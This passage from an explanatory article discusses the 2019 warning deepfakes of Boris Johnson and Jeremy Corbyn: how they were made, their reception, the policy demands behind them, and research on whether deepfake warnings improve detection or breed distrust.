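# The 2019 deepfakes of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn endorsing each other

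## What were the two videos, and how were they made?

On 12 November 2019, a month before a general election in the United Kingdom, two short videos appeared on Twitter. They seemed to show Boris Johnson, the Conservative prime minister, and Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition Labour Party, endorsing each other. The videos were deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The think tank Future Advocacy and the artist Bill Posters released them as a warning about online disinformation (false or misleading material spread to deceive people), and each ended with the politician's likeness admitting that the video was fake.

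Polling day was 12 December, and either Johnson or Corbyn was going to be the next prime minister, so a leader who endorsed the other would be asking his own supporters to hand his rival the government. The two also disagreed about Brexit, the issue that had led to the election. British voters had chosen to leave the European Union in a 2016 referendum, but more than three years later Parliament had still not settled how. Johnson promised to leave by the end of January, while Corbyn promised a new deal and a second referendum. Anyone who followed British politics would have known within a sentence that something was wrong, but others might not have. The American reporter who covered the release in Vice's *Deepfake of Boris Johnson Wants to Warn You About Deepfakes* had barely heard either man speak and admitted that, for all she could tell, the clips might be real.

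Future Advocacy campaigned for responsible policy on artificial intelligence, and Areeq Chowdhury, its head of think tank, spoke for the project. Digital Trends' *Prophet or puppet-master?* describes Posters as a former street artist who turned to digital work after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy was accused of harvesting Facebook data to target voters. In June 2019 he and the artist Daniel Howe showed an installation in Sheffield called *Spectre*, which included deepfakes of Kim Kardashian, Donald Trump and others. The one that made Posters well known showed Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, boasting of his control over billions of people's stolen data. According to Vice's *This Deepfake of Mark Zuckerberg Tests Facebook’s Fake Video Policies*, engineers at the Israeli company Canny AI took a more or less arbitrary 21 seconds from a seven-minute address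 Zuckerberg gave in 2017 and rebuilt his face frame by frame to follow a voice actor's. Vice judged the result fairly realistic with the sound off. Canny AI also worked on the election videos, and their sound was a weakness too.

### From greeting to confession

The fake Johnson begins with "Hi folks" and a few lines on the country's division since 2016, argued with "vim, and vigour". This opening could pass for his ordinary stump speech. About 20 seconds in, according to Digital Trends (2019), he says he wishes to rise above the divide and endorses Corbyn, his "worthy opponent". He adds, "Only he, not I, can make Britain great again," according to the transcript in The New European.

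In the closing passage, the reveal, the fake politician says that he is a deepfake. Johnson's begins with a reference to Homer's Odysseus, who told the Cyclops Polyphemus that his name was Nobody. The fake Johnson says that he too is nobody, "a 'deepfake' to be precise". He warns that unregulated deepfake technology feeds misinformation and erodes trust, then directs viewers to Future Advocacy's website and urges them to "rugby tackle deepfakes, not children". (In 2015 the real Johnson knocked over a ten-year-old boy during a game of street rugby in Tokyo.) He ends with a Latin phrase, *castigat ridendo mores*, which roughly means that comedy corrects manners by laughing at them. The real Johnson was fond of classical allusions, and the reveal includes two in under a minute.

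Corbyn's script uses his own phrases. He says that he called for "a kinder, gentler politics" and is now taking on the toxic culture of Parliament by backing Johnson, a prime minister who works "for the many, not the few", which was Labour's slogan. City AM's *General Election 2019* (2019) quoted the start of his reveal, in which he tells people not to listen to him because "I'm not even sure who I am". He then says he may be "one of the thousands of deepfakes on the internet", a line that appears in Coda Story's *Deepfake videos of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn emerge*.

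A deepfake researcher pointed out on Twitter that Future Advocacy's logo appeared in the corner of the picture only at the reveal (The Daily Dot, 2019). Anyone who cut a video off before that point would have an unmarked endorsement.

### Replacing a mouth

Posters called the method video dialogue replacement. The maker keeps real footage of a speaker and regenerates the area around the mouth to match a new voice recording. In a face swap, the better-known kind of deepfake, the maker instead puts one person's face on another person's body. Johnson's eyes, hair and gestures came from the original footage, and the area from his nose to his chin was generated.

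Canny AI had developed the technique to improve dubbing. Omer Ben-Ami and Jonathan Heimann founded the company in 2017 because, they told NoCamels (2020), they found dubbed television awful to watch and wanted actors' lips to match the language the audience heard. Their algorithm is proprietary, but most of the sequence is clear because Posters listed the stages of the work on the election videos and the founders described their part to reporters on other occasions.

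According to Dawson (2019), in *The artist behind the Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn deepfakes*, the team started with existing footage of each politician and wrote the scripts from it. The visual-effects site fxguide tried Canny's service in 2020 and reported in *CannyAI VDR; face replacement as a service* that the system worked best with one face in the frame, even lighting, no motion blur and nothing passing in front of the mouth. The words in the original clip did not matter, but the body language did, because the fake keeps the original head movements and gaze. An editor therefore has to choose a clip in which the speaker nods and pauses in roughly the right places. Footage of a politician talking straight to the camera is close to ideal.

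The impressionist Darren Altman, known from the television show *Britain's Got Talent*, then performed the scripts. Bill Posters' *BBC News embedded throughout making of ‘Partly Political’ Broadcast deep fakes* (2019) shows that the team filmed him as well as recording his voice. They needed the film because Canny's system took its mouth movements from it. Discussing the Zuckerberg video, Ben-Ami told Putterman (2019), in *Zuckerberg video about 'billions of people's stolen data' is a deepfake*, that the software next trains on the politician's and the actor's videos together until it can reconstruct each of the actor's facial movements on the politician's face. The first round of training took 12 to 24 hours.

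Canny was inspired by a 2017 University of Washington system, described in fxguide's *Canny AI*, that produced video of Barack Obama from sound alone. The learning process is easiest to follow in that earlier system. Supasorn Suwajanakorn and colleagues had 14 hours of film of Obama speaking, which showed his actual mouth shape as he made each sound. Given a stretch of sound, the network predicts the mouth shape as a short list of numbers. The training program compares that prediction with the shape in the real frame and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error slightly. After many rounds, the network can produce a plausible sequence of mouth shapes for a sentence Obama never spoke.

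This is harder than looking shapes up in a table because different sounds can share a shape (the lips close for *p*, *b* and *m* alike), and lips often move before the sound starts. The network therefore has to use the sound just after each frame as well as the sound before it. Once it has the shapes, the system draws the skin, lips and teeth, and places the new lower face over the original head.

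Canny's version was driven by video of an actor's face, which Ben-Ami still considered more accurate than using sound alone in 2020. The actor does not have to look like the target. For a demonstration in which world leaders sing John Lennon's "Imagine", Heimann mouthed the song, "very badly" by his own account, and the software transferred his lip movements to Kim Jong-un and Justin Trudeau. Not every shot needs hours of footage. About 60 frames were enough for one side-on shot of Trump, because the system had already been trained on many other lips from that angle.

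The last steps on Posters' list were post-production and visual effects. In this kind of work, that usually means blending the edge of the new region into the old skin, matching the light and removing flicker between frames. Some seams stayed visible. Chowdhury told Coda Story that people trying to spot a deepfake should look closely at the edges of the face.

The accounts differ slightly on the order of events. The Big Issue's *Forget fake news* says the team recreated the faces first, then added Altman's voices, then matched the lips. Canny's description of the Zuckerberg job puts the actor's performance first. Both are probably partly right. The words spoken in the training footage don't matter, so the team could have built a working model of each politician's lower face before Altman gave his final reading. But they must have made the finished frames after the performance that the frames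 imitate.

### The trouble with Corbyn's voice

This process doesn't change the sound. The voices in the two videos were human impressions, and Corbyn's was plainly the worse. The Big Issue thought it revealed that the video was fake, and Computer Weekly's *Deepfake it until you make it* compared it to the playwright Alan Bennett standing in for one comedian in a sketch about somebody else.

The most likely reason is that Corbyn was not one of Altman's usual impressions. *Celebrity Impressionist Deepfake with Boris and Jeremy…* (2019), published by his agency, Great British Voices, lists eleven of the people he imitates, including Johnson, Ozzy Osbourne and Brian Blessed but not Corbyn. Johnson's delivery was also so close to self-parody that even an exaggerated imitation could pass, whereas Corbyn spoke quietly and gave a mimic much less to imitate.

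A machine-made voice was already possible. Ten days after the release, a film by two artists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology premiered in Amsterdam. It showed Richard Nixon announcing the deaths of the Apollo 11 astronauts, in a speech his staff had drafted in case the moon landing failed. Canny made the face by the same method as for Johnson and Corbyn, and the company Respeecher converted an actor's reading into Nixon's voice. The work took more than half a year, according to Scientific American's *A Nixon Deepfake, a 'Moon Disaster' Speech and an Information Ecosystem*. Chowdhury told The Big Issue that it would be at least a few years before deepfakes could do without a human impressionist. That was right in that Respeecher still needed an actor, but the actor no longer had to be a good mimic. The Corbyn video had fallen short because its mimicry was weak.

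### Six months, two months, four weeks

Press reports gave several durations for the project, each measuring something different. The Big Issue gave six months for the whole project. Work would then have started in May 2019, before Johnson was prime minister, so the earliest work can hardly have been on these scripts. Recreating the faces took two months. Posters mentioned four weeks, which is how long a BBC crew from the *Victoria Derbyshire* programme followed the team, though he also wrote that the filming covered everything from scriptwriting to visual effects. If so, much of the production fitted into about a month.

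Compared with these, computing seems to have been a minor part of the effort, since Ben-Ami described only 12 to 24 hours of training. Most of the time went into work by an artist, an impressionist, a specialist company and the staff of a think tank, who chose material and redid what was unconvincing. None of them gave a cost in the announcements, but the budget was that of a small team, far below a film studio's.

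Chowdhury drew a stronger conclusion, telling Coda Story that a small think tank was now doing work that had once needed a Hollywood production company. This is true, but the think tank had hired one of the few firms in the world that specialised in the technique. Giorgio Patrini, who ran Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that tracked deepfakes, gave a better indication of what people with ordinary skills could do. He said in Prospect's *It's not male politicians who edited "deepfake" videos target* (2019) that computing students could make fairly realistic videos after a few weeks' practice. In 2019, a determined amateur could therefore make a passable deepfake, but one fit for national television still took professionals some months.

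Very little of that labour is left in 2026. Jonathan Bronfman, head of the visual-effects company MARZ, told the language-industry publication Slator that a user can feed footage and a dialogue track into its LipDub tool and have a lip-synced picture in 30 seconds. Bronfman is selling the tool, and his figure leaves out the script and the recording, but it covers the step that took Canny most of a day. Voice-cloning software has also removed the need for someone like Altman to perform the voices. Parties now routinely use synthetic video in their campaigns. When an AI-generated advertisement from Benjamin Netanyahu's Likud caused outrage in Israel, the party released another version with a different character, as i24NEWS reported in *Netanyahu accused of mocking Eisenkot's slain son in AI-generated campaign ad*.

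### Were they deepfakes at all?

The Canary (2019), a left-wing British news site, called the videos shallowfakes rather than deepfakes. Shallowfakes are misleading clips made with ordinary editing, such as cutting, slowing or re-captioning, without machine learning. The Canary argued that in a true deepfake, software recreates both the face and the voice, and the result is undetectable. In these videos, it said, a man was doing impressions, and one of them was comically bad.

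The argument has some support from Posters himself. Speaking about *Spectre* in Creative Review's *Bill Posters on deepfakes and transparency*, he said that a deepfake typically combines a synthesised image with synthesised audio. And fxguide distinguished Canny's method from deepfakes, which it said put a different person's face on a body.

Neither point establishes The Canary's conclusion. "Typically" allows for exceptions, and fxguide's narrower definition concerns whose face it is, not the voice. Most usage is broader. *How to spot deepfake videos and AI audio*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, counts material in which AI tools mimic either a person's face or their voice. An article in The Conversation on the 2019 Canadian election explicitly allowed for a voice actor. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, called the Zuckerberg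 video a "lip sync deepfake".

Undetectability is a poor test, since any deepfake would stop being one as soon as somebody spotted it. The Canary's own examples of shallowfakes also count against the test. One was a clip of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that somebody had slowed down to make her sound drunk, which took only a speed control. It took a trained neural network to make Johnson's mouth form words he had never spoken, so the pictures were deepfakes by the definition used here, with a human voice laid over them. The Canary also worried, more reasonably, that an unconvincing fake of Corbyn might leave viewers thinking deepfakes were nothing to fear.

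### The first in a live election?

The makers claimed in the project's press release, Bill Posters' *‘Deep Fakes’ of UK Politicians Call for Policies to Combat Misinformation* (2019), that nobody had released deepfakes of political candidates during a live election before. They made a narrower claim to Vice, saying they were the first, and at that point the only, people to release deepfakes of these particular politicians during an election.

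Earlier deepfakes could also fit the broad claim. In June 2019 a YouTube user posted several of Andrew Scheer, Canada's Conservative leader, including one that put his face on the comic character Pee-wee Herman in an old public service announcement about drugs (CTV News, 2019). Scheer was going to be a candidate in that October's election, but the campaign had not begun, so a strict reading of "live election" excludes him.

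The press release's claim is harder to judge against a Spanish clip, in which a group called FaceToFake put the faces of five party leaders, including the acting prime minister Pedro Sánchez, on the heroes of the 1980s television series *The A-Team*. Spain voted on 10 November 2019, two days before the British videos came out. The Local wrote about the clip after the vote, when it had already gone viral. The press release was wrong by a matter of days if FaceToFake uploaded the clip before polling day, but the clip doesn't disprove the claim if it was uploaded afterwards.

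The evidence is better for Britain. On 18 November, the charity Full Fact wrote in *Digitally altered Diane Abbott video* (2019) that it had so far seen no deepfakes in the campaign except those intended to warn people about deepfakes. So the claim about Britain is probably sound, while the worldwide claim depends on the date of a Spanish comedy clip.

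## What did the makers want, and how were the videos received?

The fake Johnson sent viewers to a web page where Future Advocacy set out four challenges, which City A.M. printed the same day:

- detection: whether anyone can catch a deepfake at the moment of upload, or only once it has spread;
- the liar's dividend: the advantage a dishonest person gains when the existence of deepfakes lets them dismiss real footage as fake;
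- regulation: what limits the law should put on making deepfakes, and whether anybody could enforce them;
- damage limitation: how to manage the effects when regulation fails, and whose job that is.

Chowdhury told The Big Issue that the liar's dividend was "the big threat" and that he had no solution to it. He also admitted to Coda Story that he did not know how to show people which videos to trust. He was more certain about regulation, and thought lawmakers should act before the fakes were perfect. He also suggested compensating victims for damage.

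In the press release, Bill Posters wrote that the think tank Future Advocacy was using the videos to "crowdsource potential policy solutions". No list of submissions, summary or policy paper from the exercise has surfaced, and it is unclear whether few people sent ideas or Future Advocacy never published them.

### Demands on Parliament

The campaign wanted the parties to work together to update the law to cover fake news, targeted political adverts and deepfakes. Chowdhury complained that politicians had left disinformation to the technology companies, and said responsibility for democracy lay "in the corridors of Westminster not the boardrooms of Silicon Valley".

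Bill Posters wanted Parliament to act on findings it already had. These came from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which had investigated the Cambridge Analytica affair, and from the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) Committee, which opened an inquiry into disinformation in 2017 and published its final report in February 2019. In *Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation* (2019), the committee wrote, "The age of inadequate self regulation must come to an end." According to Inforrm's *DCMS Committee publishes its final report, Disinformation and fake news* (2019), the MPs called for a compulsory code of ethics for technology companies and an independent regulator that could take offenders to court. They also wanted social media companies to be required to remove proven sources of disinformation,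 and they judged electoral law "not fit for purpose".

The committee's proposal on inferred data was the most directly relevant to targeted advertising. Inferred data are the guesses a company makes about a person, such as how they might vote, from what it already knows about them. The MPs wanted the law to protect these guesses as strongly as personal information.

Posters said it was "staggering" that none of this had become law after three years. The final report was nine months old, so he was presumably counting from the 2016 referendum, but his complaint was otherwise fair. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom (2019) noted that the government had adopted one recommendation from the committee's interim report, to stop using the term "fake news", and had given many of the others no substantive answer. According to *Parliament and electoral interference*, the committee later accused ministers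 of ignoring its call for a searchable public archive of online political adverts. The government did have a new online harms regulator in mind, however, because the MPs demanded a veto over who would run it in the same statement.

Posters' most drastic demand was that the government force Facebook and Google to stop political advertising and completely ban microtargeting, which means collecting data about people and using it to decide who sees which advert. Vice reported two objections from experts. The first was that a ban on political adverts can hurt little-known candidates and push voters towards partisan cable news, though this applies more to the United States than to Britain, where paid political adverts are already illegal on television. The second was that laws against deepfakes, such as those California and Texas had just passed to protect candidates at election time, might stifle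 free speech. Future Advocacy's own videos were an awkward case for any such law, since they put invented words in two candidates' mouths a month before polling day.

### Facebook, Twitter and Google go different ways

The makers cited two recent decisions on advertising as evidence that companies could not be left to set the rules. Posters wrote that Facebook had changed its policy "only last week" to profit from politicians' lies, but his dates were wrong. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who had become Facebook's head of global affairs, explained the policy in a speech on 24 September 2019. Clegg (2019) stated in *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech* that Facebook had exempted politicians from its fact-checking programme for more than a year. It would not send their posts or adverts to its independent fact-checkers, although it would reject an advert that reused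 a link, photo or video the checkers had already debunked.

Facebook then loosened a second rule. It had banned adverts with "deceptive, false or misleading content", but that autumn it narrowed the ban mainly to claims that fact-checkers had debunked, according to The Guardian's *Facebook exempts political ads from ban on making false claims*. The fact-checkers did not check politicians, so politicians' adverts were largely exempt. On 4 November Firstpost (2019), citing CNN, reported that Facebook had confirmed the policy would apply to the British election. This is probably the news Posters had in mind.

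His underlying complaint was sound. First Draft's *Thousands of misleading Conservative ads side-step scrutiny thanks to Facebook policy* described the result during the campaign. Will Moy, the head of Full Fact, told First Draft that the charity's work for Facebook did not cover parties' adverts, though it still checked the parties' claims independently.

The profit motive is more doubtful. *Twitter's Ban on Political Ads Puts More Pressure on Facebook* (Abril and Sherman, 2019) reported Zuckerberg's estimate that politicians' adverts would bring in 0.5% of Facebook's revenue the following year. He said he did not think private companies should censor politicians.

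Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, by contrast, announced on 30 October that the company would ban political adverts from 22 November. He argued that people should earn an audience for political messages rather than buy one, and that a company could not credibly fight misleading information while taking money to force it on people. The ban cost Twitter little, since political adverts had brought in a few million dollars at most during the 2018 American midterms, against annual revenue of $3 billion.

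Neither policy would have affected the two deepfakes. Future Advocacy posted them as ordinary tweets, and Twitter's ban on adverts didn't apply to those, as the eMarketer analyst Jasmine Enberg pointed out when Twitter announced it. Facebook's exemption was for politicians, and Future Advocacy was a think tank. But the decisions did support Chowdhury's broader point, because two companies had set opposite rules for the same election without any say from Parliament. Even Clegg asked for new regulation in his speech, so Facebook and its critics agreed that governments should write rules for the internet, though not on what the rules should be.

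Google partly met Posters' demand eight days after the videos came out. *An update on our political ads policy* limited the targeting of election adverts to age, gender and postcode, starting in Britain within a week. It also named deepfakes as an example of what Google's advertising rules forbade. It did not mention the videos, and the change was modest in Britain because Google already stopped parties there from targeting people by their political views.

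### Which danger?

The two partners warned of somewhat different dangers. Chowdhury called deepfakes a threat to democracy and, in an interview with Digital Trends, compared them to climate change because they would affect everyone and only collective action would help. Posters wrote the day after the release that campaigns were not actively using deepfakes. He saw the "real dangers" as social media platforms and targeted advertising that nobody controlled. He told Dawson that Facebook's policy made political deepfakes "kind of redundant". A politician who can pay to show a plain lie to the voters most likely to believe it has little need to fake a video of a rival.

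This was an odd thing to hear from a man who had just spent months making two deepfakes. It makes more sense if the deepfakes were meant to draw attention to the duller subject of personal data. Chowdhury also listed targeted adverts among the problems, so they differed only in emphasis. But the deepfakes were more memorable than the subject they were meant to promote. Someone who watched only the Johnson video would have learned that deepfakes were dangerous and heard nothing about advertising.

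The two dangers can also combine. Ó Fathaigh, Dobber and colleagues (2021), in *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors*, imagine one deepfake in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announces cuts to farm subsidies, and another in which she criticises Dutch fishing methods. A French dairy farmer would probably react more strongly to the first, and a Dutch fisherman to the second. Microtargeting lets a propagandist send each fake only to the people it will upset, which makes it hard for journalists and fact-checkers to respond.

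### The audience

The BBC gave the project its largest known audience. The *Victoria Derbyshire* programme showed a ten-minute film about it on the morning the clips were released, and according to Bill Posters, a three-minute version had more than half a million views on Instagram by the next day. The BBC's caption began by calling the video fake, so most of those viewers probably knew that it was. Posters gave no comparable figure for the clips posted on their own on Twitter, where viewers had only the reveal to show them that the clips were fake.

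The Sun, the Daily Mirror, The Telegraph and CNN also covered the videos, and the word "deepfake" trended on Twitter. The actor and writer Stephen Fry tweeted that such fakes would become "less and less detectable" and urged people to support Future Advocacy, according to *Deepfake political ads not as disturbing as the real thing*, a post on the blog of JOMEC, Cardiff University's journalism school.

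People disagreed about whether the clips would fool anyone. Richard Forno, assistant director of the Center for Cybersecurity at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told Digital Trends that "the average person would probably believe them", though this was his impression rather than a test result. Many Twitter users were less impressed. The Daily Dot collected their replies, which included "poor effort" and complaints about the "wonky" voices. The Corbyn impression also drew mockery in the press.

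The deepfake researcher who had noticed that the logo appeared late thought the people mocking the videos were too confident. She wrote that the real Johnson "always sounds like that" and that a parent sharing videos on Facebook would not know the difference. She added that even the logo would not help much, because a name as bland as Future Advocacy could easily belong to a genuine political campaign.

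No public response from the Conservatives or Labour has come to light. The parties may have seen nothing to gain from responding, since each video embarrassed both leaders about equally. Twitter and Facebook don't appear to have commented either. By contrast, after questions from Vice about Posters' Zuckerberg video, Facebook had said whether it would leave the clip up. Twitter had already drafted a policy to label manipulated media but not always remove it, according to a tweet reproduced in *The video of Boris Johnson endorsing Jeremy Corbyn as PM* (Mendoza, 2019).

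### Headlines without the punchline

One Twitter user compared the project to setting off a nuclear weapon to show the danger of nuclear proliferation. Computer Weekly similarly concluded that the makers were fuelling the threat they had set out to expose. As an example, it cited the Telegraph's YouTube post of the Corbyn clip, under a headline that began "Jeremy Corbyn urges voters to back Boris Johnson" and ended with "disturbing deepfake video". The post was the fifth result in a search for the two leaders' names.

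The Telegraph's headline included the word "deepfake", but two headlines quoted in Edelman's *Sex, lies and videotape* did not. The Sun's was "Jeremy Corbyn 'backs Boris Johnson for Prime Minister'", and The New European's described an "eerie video showing PM endorse Corbyn". Both articles explained that the endorsements were fake, but Edelman, a public relations firm, worried about commuters who would see only the headline and a thumbnail. The firm was advertising its advice on disinformation, so it had an interest in raising this concern. The New European may have used more than one headline, since the title on its web page does call the video a deepfake.

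The makers don't seem to have answered Computer Weekly, but Vice had asked Posters why he kept making deepfakes if he feared them. He replied that he wanted to subvert the technology "for social and artistic purposes" and would probably stop once politicians passed adequate laws. This explains why he made the videos but doesn't address what newspapers did with them. A permanent on-screen label would have prevented much of the trouble, but it would also have spoiled the surprise.

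None of the coverage identifies a voter who took either endorsement seriously, so the harm Computer Weekly feared remains a possibility. An academic journal article provides better evidence that the clips lost their context. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues used the Johnson video as their example of a deepfake in a passage on how foreign propagandists might exploit the technology. They wrote that during the 2019 campaign Johnson "was seen and heard endorsing" Corbyn, and that the video itself later showed this had never happened. Their text does not name the makers or explain that the clip was a warning. A footnote cites Vice's article, whose title makes the purpose clear, but a reader who skips the footnote could easily take the clip for a real attempt to deceive voters.

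### The women in most deepfakes

Prospect objected on the day of the release that politicians were the wrong victims to worry about. In a 2019 study, the tracking company Deeptrace had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as the year before. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and all of the pornographic videos targeted women.

Nearly all the women in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment, because the software still needed video or hundreds of photographs of a face, which celebrities had. But women with no public profile were becoming targets too. Someone had put the face of Noelle Martin, an Australian law student, into videos on pornographic sites, and people had been able to use an app called DeepNude to "undress" photographs of clothed women. Pornhub had promised in February 2018 to remove deepfakes as soon as it knew about them, but Prospect found some that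 had been up for months, a few with more than a million views.

Both makers largely accepted the point. Posters told Dawson that people should focus on how deepfakes exploited women's bodies, identity and privacy, and he hoped the election videos would lead to action on clips that never went viral. Chowdhury said that pornographic deepfakes made money for their makers, which gave them a reason to produce more. He was thinking of the victims of these deepfakes when he suggested compensation. Even so, neither the press release nor the four challenges mentioned sexual deepfakes, so a politician who read only those would have thought the technology was mainly a problem for politicians.

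### Real politics was strange enough

Other critics thought deepfakes distracted from how politicians already campaigned. Martin Moore, who wrote *Democracy Hacked*, told Prospect there was "still a way to go" before deepfakes became a real problem in elections. He was more concerned about shallowfakes, such as the interview with Labour's Keir Starmer that the Conservatives had edited a week earlier, and about the many other online weaknesses of electoral systems.

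The JOMEC post echoed Fry's fears for the future but described the real campaign as already hard to believe. Ian Austin and John Woodcock, both former Labour MPs, had just endorsed Johnson over Corbyn. David Gauke, until recently a Conservative cabinet minister, had said that traditional Conservatives who voted for the Liberal Democrats were right to do so. Johnson's first election broadcast showed him walking around an office and answering questions about fish and chips, which the post presented as a way of drawing attention from his policies. Detection software would not have flagged any of this footage, because it was genuine.

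Posters had little reason to disagree with Moore, since he had himself said that deepfakes were not yet part of political campaigns. Chowdhury had a better answer, telling The Big Issue that laws are slow to catch up with technology, so people should be planning for what it might do in five or ten years. Moore was talking about the current election, so both could be right.

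## Does a deepfake made as a warning inform people or make them doubt everything?

The BBC's film got half a million views on Instagram, but a view count doesn't measure whether anyone learned from the warning. To find out how the video affected people, a researcher has to question viewers and compare their answers with those of similar people who watched something else. No such study has surfaced for the Corbyn video, or for either video with its reveal. The closest is a set of German experiments that used the Johnson endorsement with the reveal cut off.

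The makers hoped that a harmless example would teach people about deepfakes before a harmful one came along. But viewers may learn only that any video might be fake, and start to doubt real footage as well. A politician caught on camera could then more easily dismiss the recording as a deepfake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. An experiment has to include real clips to tell better judgement from general suspicion, because someone who calls every video fake will correctly identify every deepfake.

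### The Johnson endorsement on its own

For *The detection of political deepfakes* (2022), Appel and Prietzel chose the Johnson video because few deepfakes at the time were both well made and politically serious. They kept the endorsement and cut the second half, which they said "contained gibberish". That half revealed that the video was fake, and it included Latin and a reference to Odysseus. If two psychologists who study deepfakes took it for gibberish, some ordinary viewers presumably missed the point too. Appel and Prietzel also disguised some poor lip-sync as buffering, which made their version slightly more convincing than the original.

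In the first experiment, 199 people in Germany watched the clip and wrote down what they had thought while watching. The instructions didn't mention fakes, but 82 people (41%) said or suspected that the video was one. Fifty mentioned what Johnson said and 41 mentioned technical faults, with some overlap. People also answered seven questions whose intuitive answer is wrong, and each extra correct answer went with about 23% higher odds of spotting the fake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, reports a similar pattern in several studies. Some of those relied on people admitting that they had shared a deepfake by mistake, so they missed any fakes that people never noticed.

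A second group of 233 people rated how likely the clip was to be manipulated, giving it an average of 5.34 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant undecided. This is weaker evidence of skill because the question mentioned manipulation and both clips in the experiment were fake. A participant who had become suspicious of everything would also have scored well.

The third experiment tested whether the clip could do harm. Appel and Prietzel wrote a false news article claiming that a whistleblowing website had leaked the video, and that Johnson might have recorded it when his Brexit talks seemed to be failing. All 445 participants read the article, and about half watched the clip first. Those who had seen the clip rated the article's accuracy at 3.13 out of 7, against 2.98 for the others. The two groups' ratings of Johnson's leadership were nearly the same (3.68 and 3.60). Neither difference was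 statistically significant, so the clip did no measurable damage, even with a false story to support it. But the participants were Germans watching in English after the election, and British voters in November 2019 had more at stake.

### Obama with and without the explanation

The best evidence on the effect of revealing that a video is fake comes from an earlier warning deepfake. In 2018 BuzzFeed and the comedian Jordan Peele released a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, before the screen splits to show Peele doing the voice. *New article* (Chadwick, 2020) announced an experiment on this video by Chadwick and Cristian Vaccari, both at Loughborough University. They showed 2,005 people in the UK one of three versions, then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump a "dipshit", as he appears to in the video.

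| Version | Yes | Don't know | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, insult only | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

The reveal left fewer people unsure, but it did not reduce the share who believed that Obama had said it. About one in six of those who had just watched Peele explain the trick still answered yes. Some of them may have taken "ever" in the question to include private conversations and guessed that Obama had said it in one, without being fooled by the video.

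Vaccari and Chadwick also measured trust in news on social media, using a four-point scale. Viewers of the cut versions were 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure about the insult, and unsure people scored 0.175 of a point lower on trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.015 of a point, which is statistically reliable but tiny. This estimate assumes that the uncertainty caused the lower trust, but only the videos were assigned at random, and people who felt unsure may have been warier in other ways. When the pair summarised the study for the Washington Post, editors changed the headline, and Chadwick told readers to ignore the new one because it "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

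Every participant saw some version of the deepfake, so the experiment shows that a reveal is better than no reveal. It can't show whether people who watch a deepfake with a reveal end up more or less trusting than people who never see one. A campaigner would need to know this before releasing a deepfake.

### When the warning sits above a real video

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, compared people who received a warning with people who received none. The warning was a written notice rather than a deepfake. It appeared above a clip and explained that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said, but it didn't indicate whether that clip was fake.

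In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. They then rated how far they agreed that the clip was fake, on a scale from −3 to +3. The notice raised the average rating by 0.5 for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real recording. If the notice had helped people tell the two apart, it would have raised the rating much more for the deepfake.

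The second experiment used real footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights, an unusual position for a Republican. Among 1,925 people who knew that Romney was a Republican, the notice raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered by 14.1 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion, leaving people less well informed about his record even though no politician had lied to them.

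This is the clearest evidence that a warning can backfire, but the study tested one alarming notice, which people read immediately before the clip they were judging. Ternovski and colleagues cautioned against applying the result to every kind of information about deepfakes. They did not know how quickly the suspicion would fade or whether repeated news coverage would strengthen it.

### Chowdhury runs a test

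Areeq Chowdhury later became head of policy for data and digital technologies at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. His profile at CSaP, a science policy centre at the University of Cambridge, still lists the Johnson and Corbyn deepfakes as his most notable project. While at the Royal Society, he helped run an experiment on whether content warnings help people detect deepfakes. He and three academics published it as *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023).

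In one experiment, 1,093 people in the UK each watched five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. In a group that saw only real clips, 34.1% reported something out of the ordinary. In another group, one of the five clips was a well-made deepfake, and about the same share, 32.9%, reported something out of the ordinary.

A third group also saw the deepfake, but learned beforehand that at least one clip was fake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else, and 45% chose more than one clip, so they labelled at least one real video as fake. This was a strict test, because someone who judges each of the five clips correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only about 12% of the time (0.65⁵). Among people who chose exactly one clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice what guessing would give. People had some ability to find the deepfake, but not enough to rely on when deciding what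 to believe.

The warning may have caused the false accusations, but this experiment can't prove it, because the groups without a warning answered a different question. The results on prior knowledge are a bigger problem for a public awareness campaign. Without a warning, people who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but the difference was no larger among those who had seen the fake. In the warned group, people who already knew about deepfakes were no better than anyone else at identifying the fake.

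Lewis and colleagues set out a simple model that shows why extra suspicion is costly while most videos are real. Call the share of videos that are fake *f*, the share of fakes a viewer catches *d*, and the share of real videos the viewer accepts *r*. When the viewer calls a video fake, the chance that it really is fake is:

*df* / (*df* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose one video in a hundred is fake, and a viewer is right 65% of the time about both real and fake videos. Of the videos this viewer rejects, slightly under 2% are fake (0.0065 / (0.0065 + 0.3465)). Now suppose that after a warning the viewer catches 80% of fakes but accepts only half of real videos. The viewer catches more fakes but rejects so many more real videos that the share of rejected videos that are fake falls to 1.6%. One in a hundred is only an illustration, and this share rises as fakes become more common. If half of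 all videos were fake, 65% of the videos rejected by the viewer in the first example would be fake.

### Who collects the liar's dividend?

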